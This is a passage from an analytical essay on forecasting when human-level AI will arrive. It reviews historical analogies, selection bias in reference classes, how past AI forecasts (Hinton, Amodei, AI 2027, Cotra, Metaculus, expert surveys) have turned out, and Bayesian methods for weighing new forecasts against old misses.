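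Building human-level AI, however, is more like reaching the Moon than improving aeroplanes. Another hundred years of better aeroplanes would not get anyone to the Moon, because a rocket works on different principles, and nobody has yet invented the new method that human-level AI needs. Nor does anyone know how hard the problem is. Even the right kind of method might not be enough, just as today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit from a planet with the Earth's density but twice its diameter, where gravity would be twice as strong.

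Brooks acknowledges that he held the belief first and then found an analogy to fit it, so the analogy explains his view clearly but isn't independent evidence for it. He offered it to explain his unease with forecasts of two, three or seven decades, but the actual history of flight gives a figure close to the longest of these. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first aeroplane flew and 43 years after the first liquid-fuelled rocket. Counting 66 years from 2010 gives 2076. Brooks could reply that human-level AI may be harder to achieve than a Moon landing, but then the history of flight can't supply a date.

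A reader who commented on the essay saw another difference. The space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, but AI research is likely to produce many useful partial minds on the way to human-level AI. If so, observers may get more warning than the analogy implies.

### Choosing cases after the outcome is known

Yudkowsky and Brooks chose flight as an example knowing how it had turned out. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting also rely on examples picked in hindsight. People cite old forecasts that look prescient to show that it works, or famous failures to show that it doesn't.

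Memory makes this worse, because people see successful inventions in use and forget the abandoned ones. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane, then cancelled the project, and few people mention it when they discuss how long inventions take. Brooks uses GPS to show that a technology can disappoint at first and later exceed all expectations, but he notes that the government repeatedly came close to cancelling it. If it had, nobody would now cite GPS as a slow success.

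Leaving out unfinished projects also makes the typical wait look too short. If five projects start together and take 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 years, only the first three will have finished after 60 years. Those three took an average of 40 years, but the average for all five is 60.

A fair reference class starts with a rule for what to include, written before anyone looks up the outcomes. The rule might be "every technology that a funded research programme was trying to build in 1950", and the researcher would compile the list from documents of that year. For each technology, the researcher would define success and record the forecasts, including the pessimistic ones. Abandoned projects would count as failures, and unfinished ones would stay on the list with the number of years they had taken so far.

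Suppose such a list had twenty entries, of which eight had succeeded, seven had been abandoned and five were still going. The final success rate would be between 40% and 65%, depending on how the last five turned out. Someone who remembered only the successes would put it at 100%. Davidson had no such list when he built his reference classes, so he had to guess how far to correct for forgotten failures.

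### What Muehlhauser's review found

Muehlhauser looked for data on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been. He found a few systematic studies, all with serious flaws, and then commissioned a new one with a target of at least 400 forecasts. His main finding, published by Open Philanthropy, was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That could mean a program that can only pass IQ tests, or one that beats people at chess. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. It is also hard to tell whether they forecast well or only chose easy questions, because nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time.

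The new study was also flawed, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For instance, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as wrong by thirteen years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. It also scored the forecast that fusion would not matter in 2000, although that forecast didn't say when fusion would arrive. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

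The best evidence Muehlhauser knew of came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics and checked the answers. In forecasts for one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from what happened by about 15 percentage points on average. In longer forecasts, usually for three to five years, the gap was about 16 points, though the experts became somewhat worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected, but elections and growth rates are very different from inventions, and five years is much shorter than fifty. He had found no large, reliable set of long-range forecasts on varied subjects, and asked readers to tell him if they knew of one.

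### What the four cases support

Cases chosen by their outcome can't show how often something happens, but a single one can still be a counterexample. De Marles thought that a thousand failures proved flight impossible, and one aeroplane was enough to refute that reasoning. Anyone who argues from past failures that human-level AI will never come needs a further reason, such as a physical law like the one that rules out perpetual motion.

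The Sun shows that fusion is possible, and researchers have made measurable progress toward fusion power since the 1950s, but no one has built a commercial plant. Similarly, the existence of brains and steady progress in AI do not by themselves show that human-level AI is near.

Four selected cases cannot establish how likely it is that human-level AI is near. Physicists achieved a chain reaction less than four years after learning that uranium splits, but the wait for fusion power has already lasted decades. As with cancer research and the moon landing, anyone who cites only one of the two has to defend the choice with evidence about AI itself. If human-level AI arrives as driverless cars did, working well in some settings and not in others, people may disagree for years about whether a forecast has come true.

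## How forecasts of AI progress since 2016 have turned out

Other inventions can't show how near human-level AI is, but recent forecasts about AI can be checked against what happened. Since 2016, forecasters have made well over a hundred predictions precise enough to grade, usually covering no more than the next few years. Most concern test scores, particular tasks, jobs or money.

Many people conclude from the results that AI systems do better on tests than forecasters expect but replace human workers more slowly. Epoch AI quotes a milder version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

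### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that "it might be ten years" (Smith, 2025). He therefore expected this to happen by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest.

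Hinton made a forecast about a task and gave advice about a profession. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, thinks the forecast was within Hinton's expertise but the advice was not. People often treat the two as one. For example, Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that Hinton expected computers to replace radiologists within five years, although five years was his estimate of how soon AI would outperform them.

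The advice was bad. Counts of American radiologists differ, but all show growth. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives an increase of 12% from 2010 to 2022, and the American College of Radiology gives 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. AJMC's *Decline in US Pediatric Radiology Workforce Raises Concerns About Specialized Imaging Access* gives a 30% increase, from 34,231 in 2016 to 44,524 in 2023. Employers also want more radiologists than they can find. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026, and the average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by another 5% between 2024 and 2034.

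*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, November 2026) sets Hinton's remark beside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shortage is weak evidence against his forecast, because technicians take the scans and radiologists interpret them.

The forecast about the task is harder to grade. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing AI that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but much of the evidence comes from tests. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by American regulators. Most of these models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on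 scans from other hospitals. The forecast that AI would "do better than radiologists" came true within about a year if it meant winning on particular tests, but had not come true by 2025 if it meant reading whatever scans a hospital produces.

Earlier software for reading mammograms had already shown that results in tests can differ greatly from results in clinics. In trials in the 1990s, doctors who used it were more accurate than doctors working alone. Researchers later studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors took 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

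Law and insurance also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading. Many malpractice policies don't cover diagnoses that software makes on its own.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of Works in Progress objected that the rest includes meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do, so a typical radiologist probably spends a larger share of their time on images.

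These other duties don't fully explain why the number of radiologists grew. If AI had taken over all the image reading, the remaining work would have required only 64% as many radiologists. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have raised that figure to 80% (64% × 1.25), so about a fifth of the jobs would still have disappeared. The number of radiologists grew instead, which suggests that doctors still do most of the reading.

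In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and said he expected radiologists to work with AI. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast but not of his advice, which would have made the present shortage of radiologists worse if medical schools had followed it.

### Amodei on code, and AI 2027

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

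Anthropic's figures suggest that his forecast was too early even for his own company. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, so the share was probably still below 90% eight months after his first deadline ended. The share for all software was probably lower, because few firms are likely to have adopted AI coding faster than one that sells it.

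The forecast was nevertheless right about the direction and partly right about the speed. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the code before February 2025 in the low single digits, so someone who had expected little change would have been further off than Amodei. But Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high share, and the share measures how much of the code Claude writes, not how many programmers the company needs.

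In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI capabilities then surge. They later compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they put the pace at "more like 75%". An event that the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three years and one month at 65% of the scenario's pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

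So far, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted, but not by a wide margin. However, its writers graded it themselves, and they could grade only its opening. Its boldest claim is that progress will later surge, and steady progress beforehand doesn't show that a surge will follow. The scenario also shouldn't be treated as each writer's median forecast. Epoch AI notes that one of them, Eli Lifland, has given a median date for AGI of around 2031.

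### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted what the best scores on two difficult tests would be a year later. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported the results in 2023. Epoch AI's figures come from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

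| Test | Earlier score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% (June 2022) |
| MATH: problems from high-school contests | 7% | 13% | 50% (June 2022) |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 (end of 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% (end of 2025) |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% (end of 2025) |
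| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (end of 2025) |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% (end of 2025) |

The MATH forecast was the worst of these. The forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. His mid-2022 forecasts of the July 2023 scores were better. Both results fell near the middle of his probability distributions, with MATH at the 41st percentile (he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one) and MMLU at the 66th.

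The forecasts for 2025 had smaller errors, some too high and some too low. Some respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because they thought companies would avoid publishing high ones. Many who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on it.

An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 makes it more plausible that faulty questions account for some of the gap between 88% and 80.9% on SWE-bench, an explanation Epoch AI doubted. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%.

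Respondents to the AI Digest survey were not typical experts. Most learned of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives much later dates, but the institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In an earlier tournament, which the institute ran in late 2022, experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Matthews notes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that companies are on track to spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. That money pays for far more than one training run, but spending on this scale makes the tournament's forecasts look far too low.

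### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast with a median date for AGI in the early 2050s. She first estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using five comparisons with biology that she called anchors. One was based on the computing power of the human brain, and another on all the computation that animals' brains had performed during evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow and when there would be enough.

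The relevant quantity is effective compute, which counts both the amount of computation and improvements in algorithms. If developers use 3.6 times as much computation as a year earlier, and better algorithms make each unit 3 times as productive, effective compute is almost 11 times what it was.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, attributes the error in Cotra's forecast to the growth rate she assumed for effective compute. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at Cotra's rate and about 140,000-fold at Epoch AI's.

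Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas the later estimate is 200% a year.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers find it easier to improve at a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks, and much faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

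Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence supported her estimate for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought the model was overconfident because she had treated inputs like this one as fixed numbers instead of ranges.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who also developed the semi-informative priors, published a version of Cotra's model that allows for AI speeding up AI research. Its median forecast was 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late.

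It is too early to judge Cotra's date for human-level AI. Effective compute has grown faster than she forecast, but nobody has checked her estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs, because there is no agreement that such AI exists yet. If it needs far more than she thought, it could still arrive in the 2050s or later despite the faster growth.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation for the late date. Because of social pressure, Cotra might have settled on a respectable answer in advance, in which case she would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithms had been higher. The reviewer replied that she had little room to do this, because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that Cotra did have room, since she changed about five other parts of the model when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Neither could prove what would have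 happened with a different study.

### The Metaculus tournament

Forecasting tournaments give a more balanced sample than famous predictions, because organizers choose the questions in advance and keep all the answers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

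Prieto looked at where each result fell in the site's combined probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The 69 results fitted this pattern well enough that he found no evidence of bias.

Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall result. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

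Prieto doubted that this proved a gap between test scores and real-world effects. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and do little AI training. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon afterwards.

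About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, but their average score was well below the site's usual average. The questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have put less work into them.

Asterisk describes a separate comparison of Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession. On yes-or-no questions, the forecasts beat the rule by a score of 0.88 for AI and 1.25 for all subjects. Metaculus users therefore knew something useful about AI, but their advantage over the rule was smaller there than across all subjects.

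### Milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys

AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 specific tasks in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Asterisk graded their answers in 2023. The 2016 group looked remarkably accurate, with median dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one of their 90% ranges had failed, for the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then.

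Planned Obsolescence found that AI progressed faster in language and programming than forecasters had expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years before the forecasters' median date. They had expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could by 2023.

The 2022 group did much worse. AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time Asterisk graded the survey, all before the group's median dates. For eight of them, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of success that early.

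AI had already done some of those tasks when the experts answered. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges agreed that it met the survey's poker milestone, but the experts' median forecast in 2022 was 2027. By 2021 AI had also sorted unfamiliar objects into groups and written simple Python programs, but the experts forecast 2025 for both.

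Perhaps the experts assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That assumption would have been correct for five of the milestones, which AI first met when ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey. The experts had still expected these tasks to take between four and ten years.

Asterisk suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a moderately hard problem, whatever the date. Someone who answered "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 would look prescient the first time and foolish the second if the task was done in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. If respondents had given the same number of years in both surveys, which were six years apart, the median date would have moved six years later. For a typical task, it moved about three.

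The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, when experts were asked what year one kind of image recognition would have a 50% chance of being achieved, the answer was 2020. When experts were asked how likely it was by 2026, the answer was also 50%. A person with a settled view would not give both answers, though the survey may have asked different people the two questions.

The difference between the surveys is probably smaller than it looks. All the median forecasts in the 2022 survey were for 2024 or later, so by 2023 AI could have reached milestones early but could not yet have missed a forecast date. Asterisk also marks two tasks, transcribing speech and making a 3D model from a video, as done in its table for the 2016 survey but not in its table for the 2022 survey. If neither was done, the 2016 forecasts were too late for four tasks instead of six.

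The answers about poker and the other completed tasks are more damaging, because they were already wrong when the experts gave them. Researchers can evidently publish at a leading conference without knowing what AI can do outside their own specialty. An expert who predicts that AI will someday do something it has already done could easily misjudge when it will do something harder.

### Whether tests run ahead of real work

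Test scores mostly support the popular view. Of the seven scores in the table, four were well above the forecast, two were very close to it and one was below. The Metaculus forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, so real-world effects do not always lag. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even if revenue had tripled from the correct figure, as the bolder respondents expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

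Answers to the same survey's questions about danger also showed little sign of a lag. The median respondent gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for models acting on their own, and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If those probabilities were sound and the three outcomes were independent, this would happen about 12% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the probabilities were too low. Respondents overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

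The lag is clearest in forecasts that AI will replace a whole occupation or do nearly all of some kind of work. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, explains that when software automates one or two of a doctor's tasks, the doctor spends more time on the others. The job disappears only when AI can do all of the doctor's tasks.

But the evidence for this lag comes from a few well-known remarks, including Musk's promises about driverless cars, and people remember such remarks partly because they failed. The evidence on test scores comes from contests and surveys that recorded everyone's answers. This compares individuals speaking in public with the median of a group, so some of the difference may come from who was forecasting rather than what they forecast.

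Radiology may also be an unusual case. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* cites the field's high rate of malpractice lawsuits and insurers' refusal to cover mistakes by AI. Where such barriers are lower, machines can take over quickly. They already make 94% of content removal decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress.

### What sceptics and optimists conclude

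Gans compares radiologists to the canary in the coal mine. Their job seemed especially exposed to AI, so he argues that its survival should make us more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. This is some evidence about jobs over the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because the law would keep radiologists in work even if a machine could read every scan.

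Sceptics have also revised their views. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that AI resembling a human mind was hundreds of years away. In a 2023 interview he said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. He no longer trusts his forecast, although it hasn't been proved wrong.

Matthews takes the optimists' side. He dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015 and now thinks he should have listened to the people who had them. He works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which employed several of those people, and he acknowledges that the group disagrees widely about AI. He credits the group with foresight, citing the forecasts for 2025 by Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, and Peter Wildeford, who came fourteenth. He also notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion in AI infrastructure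 investment for 2026 now looks too low.

Matthews chose these forecasters after seeing how well they had done, so we can't judge the whole group's accuracy from theirs. Success over one year is also a poor guide to longer forecasts. Cotra, for example, forecast 2025 very well, but her 2020 model greatly underestimated the growth of effective compute.

More accurate forecasts on such surveys would not settle when human-level AI will arrive either. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it sooner tended to predict higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's small advantage could easily have been chance. The 2025 results therefore gave little reason to favor one group's timeline over the other's.

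People can expect similar test scores but have very different timelines because they disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, much longer than Lifland's. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks track progress toward human-level AI. RE-Bench has neat problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Even a perfect forecast of next year's RE-Bench score would therefore not settle their disagreement.

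## How to adjust a new forecast for old misses

When someone names a new date for human-level AI, a reader has to decide how much the old misses count against it. Knowing that past forecasts were wrong isn't enough to determine the size of the correction, or even its direction, since many recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. A more careful correction involves four steps: judging how much the forecaster's dates depend on the truth, counting each piece of evidence once, choosing between a later date and a wider range, and checking whether the new forecast relies on a method that has already failed.

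### What a forecast of "soon" is worth

Suppose a reader gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, within the 0.9% to 18% range that the models of waiting produced. A forecaster then says it will arrive in that time. Her forecast should raise the reader's estimate only if she would be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

Suppose human-level AI arrives within ten years in 10 of 100 situations like this one. If the forecaster says "soon" in 6 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90, she says it three times as often when it is true (60%) as when it is false (20%). She is right in 6 of the 24 cases in which she says "soon", so her forecast raises the reader's probability from 10% to 25%. The odds formula gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9. If she doesn't say "soon", the probability falls to about 5%, because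 human-level AI arrives in only 4 of those 76 cases.

A second forecaster says "soon" in all 100 situations and is right in 10 of them. His forecast contains no information, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall below it. "Soon" would count against an early arrival only if forecasters said it less often when it was true than when it was false. This could happen if, for example, companies made their boldest promises when progress had stalled and they needed money, but a critic would have to show that they do.

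The first forecaster is useful even though 18 of her 24 alarms are false. Most alarms about a rare event are false unless the person raising them is extremely accurate, so a long list of misses doesn't prove that a forecaster knows nothing.

Old misses help to estimate how often people say "soon" when it is false, but not how often they would say it when it is true, because by most definitions human-level AI has not arrived. They still limit the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a forecast multiplies the odds, since nobody can say "soon" more than 100% of the time. In the 1972 survey that Michie reported, 27% of the computer scientists expected human-level machines within twenty years. If that is the usual rate of false alarms, one expert's "within twenty years" can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.27, or 3.7. For someone who has said "soon" every year for decades, the limit is about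 1, so hearing it from them again should barely raise the odds.

The starting probability often matters more than who makes the forecast. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a starting probability of 0.9% to 2.7%, and one of 18% to about 40%.

### Counting the same evidence once

Seventy years without human-level AI and seventy years of failed forecasts are largely the same evidence. If no such machine existed in 2000, Good's forecast for that year had to fail. That failure is equally certain whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or never, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither possibility.

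With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's simple formula gives human-level AI a 2.6% chance of arriving in the next ten years. That figure already accounts for seventy years of failure to build it. A reader who cuts it to 1.3% "because the experts have been wrong before" counts those years twice. The failed forecasts should instead affect how much weight the reader gives the next forecast.

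A failed forecast is a reason to move a new forecast's date later only if it tested an idea, such as the claim that computers of a certain speed would be enough for human-level AI.

Double counting can also make human-level AI look too close. If three forecasters reach their views independently and each view has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 10% probability to 75%. If two of them copied the third, the probability rises only to 25%. If those two each added a little knowledge of their own, enough to multiply the odds by 1.5, it rises to 43%.

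Many of the people who forecast an early arrival of human-level AI know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Ajeya Cotra, now at the research non-profit METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* acknowledges comments from Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Such discussion may well improve each person's forecast, but it makes their agreement less informative.

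They also respond to the same news. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier and named METR's report as the biggest reason. Someone who raises their estimate because of the report, and again for each forecaster who has read it, counts it several times.

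Different methods can also share sources of error. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated when AI would take over programming by extrapolating the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But all three estimates used the same model of AI progress, and the group's members chose its inputs. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. Three separate teams reaching the same date would have been stronger evidence.

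80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, though none seemed especially reliable. If the five groups were reacting to the same new AI systems, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. Likewise, ten sceptical articles that cite Simon's forecast for 1980 are evidence of only one failed forecast.

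### Moving the date or widening the range

An invented example shows two ways to use a forecaster's past errors. At the start of 2027, a forecaster predicts that human-level AI will arrive in ten years and says she is 80% sure it will arrive between 2035 and 2039. She has made nine earlier forecasts about AI whose outcomes are known. For each one, we divide the actual wait by the wait she predicted, so a ratio of 1.5 means the event took 50% longer than she predicted.

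The smallest and largest of nine past ratios give an 80% range for the new one. If the new forecast is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has a 10% chance of being the smallest, a 10% chance of being the largest, and an 80% chance of falling in between.

| Her nine past ratios | What to do | New median | New 80% range |
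|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.6, median 1.5 | Move the date | 2042 | 2041 to 2043 |
| 0.5 to 2, median 1 | Widen the range | 2037 | 2032 to 2047 |
| 0.8 to 4, median 1.5 | Do both | 2042 | 2035 to 2067 |

Moving the forecast date is right when past errors run in the same direction and their cause still applies. If the errors run in both directions, or nobody knows their cause, the right adjustment is a wider range. A short record also calls for caution, because the range from the smallest to the largest of three past ratios has only a 50% chance of containing the next one.

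A wider range makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. In the second row, human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2032, a possibility the forecaster had almost ruled out. Someone who says "experts are often badly wrong, so it can't come that soon" is treating a record of errors in both directions as if every event had come later than predicted.

This method is difficult to apply to human-level AI for two reasons. Human-level AI hasn't happened, so we don't have nine outcomes for it, and the ratios have to come from smaller milestones, which may be a poor guide. For human-level AI itself, we have only lower limits on the ratios. Good's 1962 forecast gave a wait of 16 years, and 64 had passed by 2026, so his ratio is at least 4.

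The other difficulty is that forecasts of events that happen early are settled first, as happened when Asterisk graded the 2022 survey. A list of recent forecasts that leaves out the unsettled ones will therefore make the forecaster look too cautious.

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, looked back over 18 months of forecasts by the heads of AI companies. He concluded that readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. This rough correction multiplies the promised time by one to three, so it both moves the expected date later and widens the range.

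His own forecasts needed the opposite correction. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He found that he had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster trend since 2024, in case progress slowed again. He had also underrated small early gains. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed both mistakes. Correcting a known cause is better than making a general correction, which also changes forecasts that didn't have the fault.

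In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the pace of progress they had measured to adjust the dates in their own scenario. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Lifland added time for mistakes he could not identify. An earlier model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had chosen a median of 2030, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. So he pushed the new model's forecast later too, but by less, because the group had tested it more thoroughly. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. He cut its probability of automated programming from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

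Halstead's change widened the range only on the late side, doubling the chance of a date after January 2035 from about 10% to 20%. Corrections to timelines are often lopsided like this because a forecast of 2029 can be at most a few years too late but decades too early. In another exchange, AI Futures Project noted that moving the expected date later may lower confidence simply because the uncertainty spreads over more years.

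### Whether the new forecast uses the old method

An old miss counts against a new forecast to the extent that both could be wrong for the same reason. AI's founders relied mainly on intuition, Moravec and Cotra on computing power, and many recent forecasters on measurements of the work AI can do.

The founders' intuitions failed, but that is only a weak reason to doubt a forecast based on a trend in measured performance, which nobody could have drawn in 1960. It is a much stronger reason to doubt someone who tries a new chatbot, is impressed, and names a date. Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, which is a reason to check the growth rate in similar models, not to push all their dates later.

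The best-known measured trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares this trend with data from inside AI companies. In November 2026, the horizon at 80% success for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the trend were 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as high as Google's.

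A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubled every four months in both settings, real work would lag by only about twenty months, and moving the date by that much would be the right correction. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and moving the date by a fixed number of months won't correct the forecast.

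A forecast also depends on which tasks it covers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, the tasks are more like hours or days long. Someone who extrapolates the first figure to all intellectual work may be repeating the first-step fallacy of the 1950s, even though the data are better now.

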